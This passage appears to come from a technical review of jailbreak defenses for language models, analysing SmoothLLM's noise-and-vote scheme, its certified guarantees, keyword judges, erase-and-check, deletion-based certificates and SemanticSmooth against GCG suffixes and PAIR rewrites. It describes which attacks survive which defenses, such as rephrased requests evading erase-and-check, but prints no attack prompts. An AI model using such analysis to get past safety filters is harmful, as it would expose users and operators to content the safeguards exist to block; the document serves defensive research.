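*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses with its own experiments, tested a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. With SmoothLLM, refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 8 to 10 percent, while "accuracy" fell from 94.4 to 90.7 percent. "Accuracy" here seems to mean the share of prompts that the model correctly chose to answer or refuse, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The figures fit XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that may sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. Two other defenses that rejected every safe prompt and let no unsafe one through scored 44.44 percent, which matches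 200 correct decisions out of 450.

If so, most of the drop came from unsafe prompts. The share the model complied with rose from 2.5 to 8 percent, or from about five prompts to 16. The rise in refusals of safe prompts, from 20 to 25, could easily be due to chance. Noise meant to protect refusals thus seems to have weakened them in Llama 3.1 8B. The same seems true of Phi-4, which complied with more jailbreaks under SmoothLLM in tests by Pratap and colleagues.

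Most of the large losses were measured on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both released in 2023. Newer models handle ordinary typos much better, so SmoothLLM would probably hurt their performance less on many tasks, but only testing them with SmoothLLM could confirm that.

### When the prompt stops making sense

Robey and colleagues illustrate the incoherency threshold, beyond which a prompt is no longer intelligible, with Llama 2's reply to the noisy request for an exam-cheating website. The model thanked the user for "the guidelines", then replied that the statement was not coherent and "does not make sense".

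The model's instructions probably contributed to that honest answer. Hase and colleagues reproduce a standard set of instructions for Llama 2, which tells the model to explain the problem instead of giving an incorrect answer when a question "does not make any sense, or is not factually coherent". Llama 2's reply uses almost the same words. A model without such an instruction might guess what the user meant, and a developer who waited for complaints would then set the noise too high.

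The accuracy results show no limit below which noise is harmless, although the word "threshold" also suggests one. Llama 2 had already lost 7.5 points on PIQA at q = 2 percent, and IFEval scores declined steadily. Models start to make mistakes at noise levels well below those at which they report that a prompt is unreadable.

The judge counted Llama 2's confused reply as a successful attack because it contained none of the 13 refusal phrases listed for open models, such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an".

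This mistake affects the results most when there are few copies. Suppose 30 percent of the noisy copies get a confused reply and the rest get a refusal. With two copies, both replies are confused 9 percent of the time, and the judge records a jailbreak although nobody received anything harmful. With ten copies, confused replies outnumber refusals 5 percent of the time. Robey and colleagues saw the same pattern in their results, where q = 20 percent sometimes produced a higher attack success rate than lighter noise when there were four copies or fewer.

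The judge also misclassifies some answers as refusals. The code that Robey and colleagues published searches the whole reply for the listed phrases, not just the beginning. A good answer that contains "As an example" therefore counts as a refusal, and so does a story in which a character says "Hello!" The longer list for commercial models includes "illegal", "creativity" and "self-care". A harmful reply that mentions that its advice is illegal would count as safe, which would make the measured attack success rate too low.

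Such errors can change what a user receives. Suppose ten copies of a harmless question produce four refusals and six good answers, so the majority vote should return an answer. If two of the good answers contain "As an example", the judge counts six refusals and four answers. SmoothLLM then returns one of those six responses at random, so the user has a two in three chance of getting a real refusal.

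A classifier that checks for harm would avoid these particular mistakes, though it would still not detect a misread question.

### Could the model answer the clean prompt instead?

Robey and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the noisy copies only to decide whether a prompt is an attack. It changes SmoothLLM in two ways:

1. The vote comes out as "jailbreak" only if all the replies are jailbreaks. Formally, the share of jailbreaks has to exceed (N − 1)/N instead of 1/2. With ten copies, nine jailbreaks are not enough.
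2. If the vote comes out as "not a jailbreak", the model answers the original prompt, without noise.

The paper calls this a tilted majority vote. It reports that the defended model did as well as the undefended one on IFEval at every noise level. One would expect this if the vote on harmless prompts were always "not a jailbreak", because the user would then get an answer to the clean prompt.

As written, however, the rule does not protect against attacks. The table shows what the rule would do with a judge that correctly recognizes harmful replies.

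| Prompt | Vote on the noisy copies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | Not a jailbreak | An answer to the clean question |
| Attack that noise disrupts | Not a jailbreak | The model's reply to the original attack |
| Attack that works on every noisy copy | Jailbreak | A harmful reply to a noisy copy |

Noise disrupts most GCG suffixes, so the vote would be "not a jailbreak", and the model would then receive the original prompt with the suffix intact. The rule would therefore restore an attack more often as the noise became better at disrupting it.

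The reported results do not match this reading. GCG succeeded on 58 percent of requests to undefended Vicuna and on none with the tilted vote. PAIR succeeded on 82 percent with no defense, 47 percent with ordinary SmoothLLM and 43 percent with the tilted vote. If the model had answered the clean attack prompts, both attacks should have succeeded about as often as they did without a defense. Robey and colleagues must have measured something else, and there are at least two possibilities.

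The paper's success rate may come from the vote rather than from the reply the user would get. Its proof treats the two as the same. This is correct for ordinary SmoothLLM, which always returns a reply that agrees with the vote, but wrong when the final reply comes from a different prompt. In that case, the 43 percent for PAIR would mean that 43 percent of its prompts worked on all ten noisy copies, which is surprisingly close to the 47 percent that won an ordinary majority. Even a prompt with a 90 percent chance of working on each noisy copy would work on all ten only 35 percent of the time, if the copies were independent.

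Alternatively, the paper may state the second step backwards. In that case, the model would answer the clean prompt only if it had complied with every noisy copy, and refuse otherwise. This would work with a judge that looks for refusals, and it resembles the design by Lin and colleagues, which answers the original question when the vote favors answering. But a single refusal among the ten copies would block a harmless question. If the model refused just 2 percent of noisy copies, it would reject 18 percent of harmless questions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that accuracy did not fall.

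The published code does not settle the matter. It contains only the ordinary vote and always returns a reply to a noisy copy.

The main difficulty for any rule of this kind is choosing the judge. A judge that checks replies for harm gives a good answer and a refusal the same label, so it cannot distinguish a harmless question from an attack that the noise has stopped. Only the harmless question should go to the model in its clean form. A judge that checks for refusals can distinguish the two, provided the model refuses the disrupted attack rather than misunderstanding it. A developer could also check the reply to the clean prompt for harm before releasing it, but that check would then provide much of the protection, and the noise might add little.

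### Code and long prompts

There is very little published evidence on how SmoothLLM affects programming or long documents. Noise is likely to do the most harm to these requests, because q is a percentage of the prompt's characters, so the number of changes grows with the prompt's length. At q = 5 percent, a 40-character question has two altered characters, while a 3,000-character contract has 150.

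Not all of those changes matter, but long prompts also tend to contain more characters that have to be right, such as digits, operators and the letters of unfamiliar names. The table gives the approximate chance that one noisy copy leaves all of these characters unchanged.

| Characters that have to be right | q = 2% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% | 0.5% |
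| 100 | 13% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

A model can repair some of this damage. If a variable name appears eight times in a program and is misspelled once, the model can infer the correct spelling from the other seven. It can't recover a price this way if the price appears only once in an invoice. Heavily altered text may also become harder to repair as it gets longer, as Zhuo and colleagues found when they inserted invisible characters.

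Extra copies do not solve this problem, because the user still gets a reply to only one of them. They also require more computation. Li and colleagues estimate that SmoothLLM and a similar defense use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as their own method adds to a request. The added wait can be short if the hardware processes the copies together. Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt for Vicuna with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. But the published code limits replies to 100 tokens by default, which is too short for most programs or a summary of a long document.

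## What do the certified guarantees establish?

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Under that assumption, Robey and colleagues can calculate how likely the vote is to defeat the suffix. The calculation does not establish that the model still understands the request, and experiments contradict the assumption. Other methods do not need this assumption, but their guarantees are narrower, and some require a classifier to ignore edits that change the meaning.

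### What randomized smoothing can certify

Randomized smoothing, the image technique that inspired SmoothLLM, turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x′) = c), where x′ is a random noisy version of x

A certificate proves that g gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of x. Many noisy versions of x could equally well have come from a neighboring input, so if f gives one label to nearly all noisy versions of x, it must also give that label to many noisy versions of the neighbor. The proof uses only how often f gives each label under the noise, so it also covers attacks within that distance that nobody has invented yet.

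For images, the noise is usually a small random change to every pixel's value. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over directly to text, because tokens come from a fixed list and there are no intermediate values between them.

Random substitution is a natural replacement, but SmoothLLM uses too little of it for the same proof to work. Suppose two prompts differ in one character, and the noise changes each character with a probability of 10 percent. The differing character survives in about 90 percent of copies, so the standard argument could certify this one-character difference only if more than 99.9 percent of all possible noisy copies got the same label. Twenty copies are too few to establish this, because even if all 20 agree, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true share is above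 86 percent. Even that certificate would cover only a one-character difference, while a typical GCG suffix adds about 96 characters.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothLLM and randomized smoothing are not directly comparable. Their own guarantee starts from an assumption about the attack.

### How SmoothLLM's guarantee works

Let the prompt be a request G followed by a suffix S, and let JB be the judge, which returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. A suffix that jailbreaks the model is k-unstable if, for every string S′ of the same length:

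JB(LLM([G; S′])) = 0 if and only if d_H(S, S′) ≥ k

Here d_H is the Hamming distance between the two strings. So the attack always works with fewer than k changes and never works with k or more. For substitution, the defense success probability follows in four steps:

1. The prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix. The noise selects M = ⌊qm⌋ positions at random.
2. The number X of selected positions that fall in the suffix follows a hypergeometric distribution, as if someone drew M balls from an urn without putting any back: P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).
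3. A random replacement from an alphabet of 100 characters matches the original one time in 100. The probability α that one noisy copy does not produce a jailbreak is therefore the sum, over all i ≥ k, of P(X = i) times the probability that at least k of the i selected characters really change.
4. The noise in each copy is independent, so the number of failed attacks among N copies follows a binomial distribution. Ties count for the defense, so the defense success probability is the sum, from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N, of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t).

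In the second step, Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i). This must be a mistake, because the printed term would make α about one in four million for q = 5 percent in the example below, whereas their charts show high success probabilities. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the correct count. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the guarantee under the same k-unstable assumption.

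Suppose that k = 5 for the average attack prompt for Llama 2, which has m = 168 and m_S = 96. At q = 5 percent, the noise selects eight characters, with an average of 4.6 in the suffix. It has a 52.7 percent chance of selecting at least five suffix characters and a 51.4 percent chance of actually changing at least five. At q = 10 percent, it selects 16 characters, with an average of 9.1 in the suffix, and α rises to 99.2 percent.

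The table shows how the result depends on k. The "one copy" columns give α, and the "ten copies" columns give the defense success probability after a vote.

| k | One copy, q = 5% | Ten copies, q = 5% | One copy, q = 10% | Ten copies, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 5 | 51.4% | 65.6% | 99.2% | Over 99.99% |
| 8 | 0.9% | Under 0.01% | 79.5% | 99.3% |

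At q = 5 percent, the guarantee falls from near certainty to nothing as k rises from 2 to 8. A defender does not know k for a suffix that an attacker has not yet written.

Robey and colleagues describe the defense's success probability as rising with both q and the number of copies, N, but more copies do not always help. With k = 5 and q = 5 percent, the probability falls from 76 percent with two copies to 66 percent with ten and 64 percent with 20. It falls because the attack succeeds on almost half of individual copies and the defense benefits from ties, which become rarer as the number of copies grows.

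The calculation is different for patches, because a patch has only m − M + 1 possible starting points. With k = 5, one patch defeats the attack 57 percent of the time at q = 5 percent and 60 percent at q = 10 percent. With ten copies, these figures rise to 78 and 84 percent. Doubling q adds little because a longer patch can still miss the suffix.

### Where the proof assumes that the request survives

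The definition of k-unstable keeps the request G intact, but SmoothLLM adds noise to the whole prompt. The proof writes a noisy copy as [Q_G; Q_S], with a noisy request and a noisy suffix, and then states:

P(JB(LLM([Q_G; Q_S])) = 0) = P(d_H(S, Q_S) ≥ k)

The noisy request Q_G appears on the left side but not on the right. Dropping it is valid only if noise in the request never affects whether the model produces a jailbreak. This condition is a version of the semantic-invariance assumption, applied to harmful requests, and neither the definition nor the theorem states it.

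The assumption matters for nearly every copy, because the definition of k-unstable does not directly cover copies in which the noise changes the request. In the example, the noise leaves the request unchanged in only 1 percent of copies at q = 5 percent, and in about one copy in 14,000 at q = 10 percent.

This assumption can fail without weakening the guarantee. If garbling a request makes the model less likely to produce harmful content, the true success probability is higher than the formula gives. The guarantee fails when the noise breaks the suffix but the model complies with the misspelled request anyway. If this happens in half of the copies with a broken suffix, then at q = 10 percent and k = 5, α drops from 99.2 to 49.6 percent, and the success probability with ten copies drops from almost 100 to 61 percent. If it happens in only a fifth of those copies, the vote still succeeds 99.3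 percent of the time. Phi-4's higher compliance under SmoothLLM suggests that such failures are possible, though the prompts in that test were role-plays without a separate suffix.

### Why a model that understands nothing would pass

Under the guarantee, every reply that isn't a jailbreak counts as a success, whether it is a refusal, a misreading or nonsense. A hypothetical model could work normally on clean text but answer every altered prompt with "This text makes no sense." If the judge reliably recognizes harmful content, every suffix is 1-unstable for this model. The formula then gives a success probability of more than 99.99 percent with two copies at q = 5 percent, although nobody with a harmless question would get an answer.

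The formula gives its best possible result when noise replaces the entire prompt with random characters (q = 100 percent), because the suffix is then almost certain to change in at least k places.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge this problem: they call q = 100 percent a trivial defense and separately require that a good defense preserve the model's usefulness. But they test that requirement only by experiment and prove nothing about how often a harmless request gets a correct answer, so the accuracy losses on harmless tasks are consistent with the theorem.

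The result also depends on the judge. A keyword judge counts such confused replies as jailbreaks, so under it the same hypothetical model would have almost no guarantee. The theorem is about the judge's label for a reply, and how informative that label is depends on the judge's accuracy.

### What if some attacks survive the noise?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured attack success rates that contradict the k-unstable assumption. Their fitted curves decay exponentially and level off above zero, at about 1.3 percent for substitution on Llama 2 and 4.3 percent for patches. Both halves of the definition therefore fail, because attacks often break after one or two character changes and a few seem to work however many characters change.

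The curves average over many suffixes, so each suffix could still have its own threshold, even though no single k fits them all. Some of the remaining successes may also be errors by the judge, since Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the floor varies with how the jailbreak detector handles each model's replies.

There is also a logical reason to doubt the definition, because it covers every possible string S′, including other suffixes that an attacker could have used. If two suffixes of 96 characters both jailbreak a model on the same request and differ in 90 places, neither can be k-unstable for any k up to 90. Random noise will practically never turn one working suffix into another, so a useful definition should be based on what random noise usually does.

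Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a noisy copy in which at least k suffix characters have changed produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε:

P(JB(LLM(Q)) = 1 | d_H(S, S′) ≥ k) ≤ ε

Q is the whole noisy prompt, and S′ is the suffix within it. The chance that one copy defeats the attack then has a lower bound:

α ≥ (1 − ε) × the sum, from i = k to min(M, m_S), of C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

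The bound pessimistically assumes that every attack with fewer than k changes succeeds. However, it is slightly too high because it counts every selected character as changed, although one replacement in 100 matches the original. In the earlier example, counting every selected character as changed would raise α from 51.4 to 52.7 percent.

### Reworking the case study

Kumarappan and Mehrotra illustrate the bound with an organization that wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 with a probability of at least 95 percent. According to their fitted curve, 4.4 percent of attacks still succeed after six changes. This is within the ε = 0.05 that the organization accepts, so they set k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and at q = 10 percent the noise selects 24 of the 240.

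The chance that at least six of the 24 changes fall in the suffix is 97.8 percent. Multiplying by 0.95 gives α ≥ 92.9 percent, so a vote over ten copies succeeds at least 99.998 percent of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe ten copies as typically enough for the 95 percent target, but the bound gives 99.5 percent with two. Their tighter bound, which uses the fitted curve for copies with fewer than six changes in the suffix, gives almost exactly 95 percent for a single noisy copy, without a vote.

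The guarantees therefore depend almost entirely on whether ε is right. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define it over whole noisy prompts, which is an improvement because measuring ε can then capture the effect of noise on the request. But their experiments applied noise only to the suffixes, so using that measurement for SmoothLLM again assumes that noise in the request makes no difference.

The 4.4 percent also seems to be a share of all attack prompts, including those that would have failed anyway. The fitted curve, extended back to zero changes, gives a success rate of only 31 percent, so about 14 percent of the suffixes that work on the clean prompt would survive six changes. With ε = 0.14, the vote over ten copies still succeeds about 99.8 percent of the time, so this correction alone weakens the guarantee only slightly.

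A more serious problem is that ε is averaged over many attacks, while the vote helps only if each attack fails on most of its own noisy copies. Suppose that 5 percent of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the rest always fail after six changes. The average survival rate is then 5 percent, as the organization requires, but adding copies cannot stop the resistant suffixes. The defense would succeed against at most 95 percent of attacks, not 99.998 percent.

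The measurements also come from two 7-billion-parameter models and from attacks that were not adapted to the defense. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say developers would have to remeasure the curve for their own model and threat. Even then, the measured ε would describe only the attacks tested. A new attack that searches for suffixes that survive noise could have a much higher ε, whereas a certificate in the original sense would cover it.

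### Can a measured refusal rate replace k?

Lin and colleagues leave k out of their main theorem, which applies to any defense that votes over altered copies. They let α(q) be the probability that one copy gets a refusal at noise level q. The vote then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if:

α(q) ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

The guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent trials is to stray far from its expected value. With ten copies and δ = 0.05, a single copy must get a refusal at least 89 percent of the time. The exact binomial calculation requires only about 70 percent, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight.

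The theorem is sound but does not establish whether a model reaches the required refusal rate. To connect the theorem to the amount of noise, Lin and colleagues add the condition α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, where L is a positive constant. They call L a Lipschitz constant, which normally means a limit on how fast a function can change, but in their formula it is the minimum rate at which refusals must rise with noise. No general property of language models implies such a rate, and Phi-4's extra failures under SmoothLLM are evidence against it. The "guaranteed" defense in the paper's title therefore also depends on an empirical assumption.

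### Erase-and-check

A guarantee doesn't have to assume that attacks are fragile. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter to label prompts as harmful or safe. Against suffixes, it works as follows:

1. The filter checks the full prompt.
2. The procedure erases the last token and checks what remains, then erases another, and so on up to a maximum of d tokens.
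3. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the procedure labels the whole prompt harmful.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions the procedure checks is the original request. The procedure therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original request without the suffix. This holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix or how well the suffix survives noise.

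The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on clean harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured 92 percent on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100 percent on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. The certificate doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their clean form, so an attacker can still use any of the 8 percent that Llama 2 misses.

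The guarantee holds only if the harmful request stays exactly the same. If the attacker misspells a word, rephrases the request or hides it in a story, none of the shortened versions matches a request that the filter is known to catch. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the request as future work. Erase-and-check is therefore strongest against the gibberish suffixes that SmoothLLM also handles well, and it guarantees nothing against persuasive rewrites like PAIR's.

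Extra text in other places makes the procedure much more expensive. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere, it has to try erasing every block of up to d tokens. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, it has to try every combination of up to d tokens. These are the numbers of versions to check for a 20-token prompt with d = 6:

| Where the extra tokens can be | Versions to check |
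|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 |

With the small filter and scattered tokens, the average time per prompt rose from 0.3 seconds for two erased tokens to 28 seconds for six. GCG suffixes are commonly about 20 tokens long. In the suffix setting, Kumar and colleagues tried checking only a random 30 percent of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90 percent of GCG attacks on the filter in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but without a guarantee.

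Erase-and-check has one advantage over SmoothLLM on harmless requests, because the model never has to recover a damaged word. The procedure only decides whether to accept a prompt, and the model can then answer the original text. However, it wrongly refuses a harmless request when a shortened version looks harmful. With Llama 2, the procedure correctly labeled 97 percent of 520 safe prompts written by ChatGPT when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

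Erase-and-check could reject some harmless prompts. "How do I kill a person in a video game?" is harmless, but erasing the last few words leaves "How do I kill a person". If the filter labels that harmful, erase-and-check has to reject the whole question. Its guarantee requires it to reject a harmful request followed by any short text, even when that text changes the meaning.

### Certificates for a limited number of edits

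Some certificates cover changes anywhere in the text, provided there are only a few. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to edit distance. It makes many copies of the input, randomly deletes elements such as bytes or tokens from each, classifies the copies and takes a vote. Although it only deletes elements, its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions.

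Suppose two texts differ by r substitutions. If the noise deletes each element with probability p, it deletes all r of the differing elements with probability p^r, and what remains of the two texts is then the same. If a share μ of the shortened copies of the first text gets a certain label, the share for the second text is at least:

μ − 1 + p^r

With two labels and an ordinary majority vote, the label cannot change as long as this is at least one half. The certified radius is therefore r* = ⌊ln(1.5 − μ) / ln p⌋. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. They estimate μ from random samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

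This certificate requires no assumptions about the attack, but it does require very heavy noise. Even if every shortened copy gets the same label (μ = 1), certifying one edit requires deleting at least 50 percent of the elements, and certifying five requires deleting at least 87 percent. If the elements are characters, deleting 87 percent of a 168-character prompt leaves about 22, too few to expect any model to answer a question from them.

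Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection. It works there because program files are long and a classifier can learn to use scattered evidence. With a classifier trained on shortened files, deleting 99.5 percent of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9 to 96.5 percent, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. Each certificate took on the order of a thousand runs of the classifier, compared with at most 20 runs in SmoothLLM's published experiments.

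Longer texts generally tolerate more deletion. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text. In tests on movie and business reviews, spam and unreliable news, the average certified radius grew by more than 50 percent, with accuracy at most 2 percent below that of earlier certified methods. The tests used 5,000 shortened copies of each text, 1,000 for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate.

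Text-CRS adds noise to the vectors that represent a text's elements and reorders them. Its certificate covers reordering and small changes to those vectors. According to Huang and colleagues, certificates of this kind typically don't cover even small edits to the text itself. One wrong letter can give a word entirely different tokens, and therefore vectors far from the original ones.

All of these certificates are for classifiers with a fixed set of labels. A developer could use one to protect a filter that sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, but none of them guarantees that a chat model's written answer stays correct.

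### Should a model ignore every small edit?

A certificate that covers every edit up to some distance also covers edits that change the text's meaning. In their paper on RS-Del, Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". The sentences differ by one word, so a sentiment classifier certified against one-word edits must give both the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

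Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). In their terms, a model is too sensitive if a small change that preserves the meaning alters its answer, and too invariant if its answer stays the same after a small change that alters the meaning. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5 for human viewers while a robust model still classifies the image as a 3.

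One study tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87 percent, the share of test images for which it provably gives the correct original label after any change within a set limit. The researchers then altered images within that limit so that people would see a different digit. The model agreed with the human labels on 60 percent of the images altered by a program and on only 12 percent of those altered by hand, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The certificate was mathematically valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when the change had made that label wrong.

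Choosing a better radius would not solve this. Tramèr and colleagues define a distance measure as aligned with human judgment if every input with the same correct label is closer to the original than any input with a different label. Edit distance fails this test for text, since "not open" is one edit from "now open" while "couch" is four from "sofa". A radius smaller than four edits lets the model treat "couch" and "sofa" differently, but a radius of four also requires it to treat "now open" and "not open" the same.

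They also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new input correctly by finding the closest labeled example. AdaptDel accepts the limitation for text and calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

One reply from defenders of these certificates is to certify fewer kinds of edits. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that covers only the replacement of words with synonyms. This avoids treating "likes" and "hates" as interchangeable, but it also leaves out misspellings and inserted text. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training on more varied examples, including altered inputs with their new correct labels, which could reduce both kinds of failure. They tested only simple digits, the one image task on which models had become strongly robust, so the size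 of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

For jailbreak defenses, the strongest reply is that the guarantee can apply in only one direction. Kumar and colleagues certify that added text cannot make a harmful request look safe. They see no need for the reverse guarantee, since an attacker gains little by getting a harmless request refused. With a one-way guarantee, too much invariance causes some wrong refusals, as with the question about the video game, but it does not let harmful requests through. A developer can measure how often this happens on harmless prompts and decide whether the rate is acceptable.

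This reply works for a filter because a filter has only two labels, and most small edits don't change which one is correct. A model that answers questions has to make many more distinctions. For example, recipe requests that specify 15 grams and 150 grams of salt are equally harmless but need different answers.

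## Does rewriting a prompt preserve its meaning better than corrupting it?

Rewriting a harmless prompt usually preserves its meaning better than changing random characters, but mistakes made in rewriting are harder to notice. `goKd` is visibly damaged, but a fluent paraphrase that leaves out a condition looks like a normal request. Rewriting also preserves the meaning of many attacks.

### How SemanticSmooth works

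Ji and colleagues proposed the defense SemanticSmooth as a replacement for character noise. Like SmoothLLM, it makes copies of the prompt and takes a vote, but the model itself rewrites each copy in one of seven ways. It can correct the spelling and grammar, put the verbs in the past tense, replace nouns and verbs with synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarize it, paraphrase it, or turn it into a document with headings.

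1. A small neural network, called the policy, gives each kind of rewrite a probability that depends on the prompt.
2. For each of ten copies, the defense draws one kind of rewrite at random from these probabilities, and the model carries it out.
3. The model answers all ten rewritten prompts, and the vote proceeds as in SmoothLLM, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

In training, the policy earned a reward when the model refused a rewritten attack or correctly answered a rewritten harmless prompt. The policy learned to choose mostly summaries and headings for attacks, and mostly spelling corrections and tense changes for harmless prompts. A spelling correction barely changes a prompt that has no errors, so the policy protects harmless prompts largely by changing them very little.

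### How it compares with SmoothLLM

The published version of the paper tests Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. These are the results for Vicuna, with attacks made for the undefended model. The first two columns show attack success rates, and the other three show scores on harmless tasks.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | IFEval | AlpacaEval | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 93.7% | 46.8% | 86.9% | 68.4% |
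| SmoothLLM, substitution | 2.7% | 50.0% | 18.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 11.3% | 55.3% | 29.2% | 70.1% | 48.4% |
| Spelling correction only | 16.7% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 81.9% | 66.8% |
| Paraphrase only | 15.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 76.0% | 49.6% |
| Summary only | 5.3% | 26.7% | 29.1% | 63.1% | 58.4% |
| Random choice of rewrite | 8.7% | 46.7% | 30.7% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| SemanticSmooth with policy | 4.0% | 22.0% | 44.2% | 84.4% | 67.4% |

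With the policy, Vicuna kept nearly all of its performance on harmless tasks, and PAIR succeeded less than half as often as it did against SmoothLLM. On IFEval, GPT-3.5 scored 64.3 percent undefended, 59.4 percent with SemanticSmooth and 34.8 percent with SmoothLLM. Llama 2 scored 44.7 percent undefended, 31.1 percent with SemanticSmooth and 14.3 percent with SmoothLLM. Ji and colleagues attribute Llama 2's larger loss with SemanticSmooth to its weaker ability to carry out the rewrites.

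The comparison favors rewriting in one respect, because it uses SmoothLLM only at q = 10 percent, and lighter noise would have done less damage. The PIQA score of 25.6 percent is far below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so many replies probably contained no usable answer. The score therefore doesn't measure how often Vicuna misread a question.

The policy's IFEval score may be slightly too high. Ji and colleagues trained the policy on 50 IFEval prompts and write that these differed from the test prompts, but they report testing on all 541 prompts in the benchmark. The other harmless tests don't have this problem, and the policy did well on them too.

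Rewriting performs much worse without the policy. A random choice among the seven rewrites scored only 1.5 points higher on IFEval than patches, and summaries scored about the same as patches. Summaries are meant to leave things out, but every condition in an IFEval prompt counts.

### One request, paraphrased and corrupted

One of the harmless prompts in the paper is a request for a poem about missing classes. The poem must have four sections, each marked "SECTION X", and end with an exact phrase. The prompt has 192 characters, so substitution at q = 5 percent changes nine of them. The table compares a real paraphrase by GPT-3.5 with an invented but typical example of the noise.

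| Part of the request | After the paraphrase | After 5 percent substitution |
|---|---|---|
| The topic, "missing my classes" | "my absence from classes" | `mis%ing my classes` |
| Four marked sections | Kept | `4 sect{ons marked with SECTION X` |
| "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" | "Is it possible to receive a refund for the classes I didn't attend?" | `Can I get my mon3y back for the clas#es I mi~sed?` |

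A person can restore every word in the last column. The paraphrase is much easier to read, but no one could recover the exact phrase from it. By the usual standard, the paraphrase has the same meaning as the original, but a model that follows it perfectly will not do what the user asked.

Noise causes problems here too. Only about 7 percent of copies keep all 49 characters of the closing phrase intact. In the rest, "exact" could refer to the damaged spelling or to the phrase the user probably typed. When Ji and colleagues tried 10 percent substitution, Vicuna copied the damage into a heading, `SEC$ION 1`, and left out the closing phrase.

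The result also depends on the rewriter. Vicuna's paraphrase kept the closing phrase word for word, and its summary kept the phrase but dropped the section marks. Its synonym version called for a poem about "my longing for absent classes", which uses the other sense of "missing", and changed the closing phrase to one about reclaiming funds. Vicuna then ended the poem with the new phrase, as the rewritten prompt called for, instead of the user's.

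### How often does paraphrase change the meaning?

On multiple-choice tests, paraphrasing lowers accuracy much less than surface noise does. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o paraphrases of questions from six benchmarks with word-level changes, such as typos, missing small words and words run together. For each model and benchmark, it used the most harmful change of each type. Averaged over the benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points of accuracy to paraphrase and 6.5 to word-level changes. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 to paraphrase and 9.3 to word-level changes. Six open models lost at most 1.2 points to paraphrase and between 7 and 9.5 to word-level changes.

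This is good evidence that paraphrasing preserves the information a model needs to pick the right option. It is weaker evidence about requests in which small details matter. GPT-4o also writes better than many of the models a developer might want to protect, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardized wording may make questions easier.

Paraphrasing often changes how certain a statement sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The expressed certainty changed in 37.5 to 64 percent of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38 percent of the radiology ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase the expressed certainty as to decrease it. In one radiology report, a lung disease was a possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase presented it as the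 cause.

The exact rates are uncertain because a model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the changes, and people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Still, a user who asks what to do about a possible diagnosis needs a different answer from one who has a confirmed diagnosis. Random noise could also corrupt "may", but would rarely change it to "is".

### Attacks that survive a rewrite

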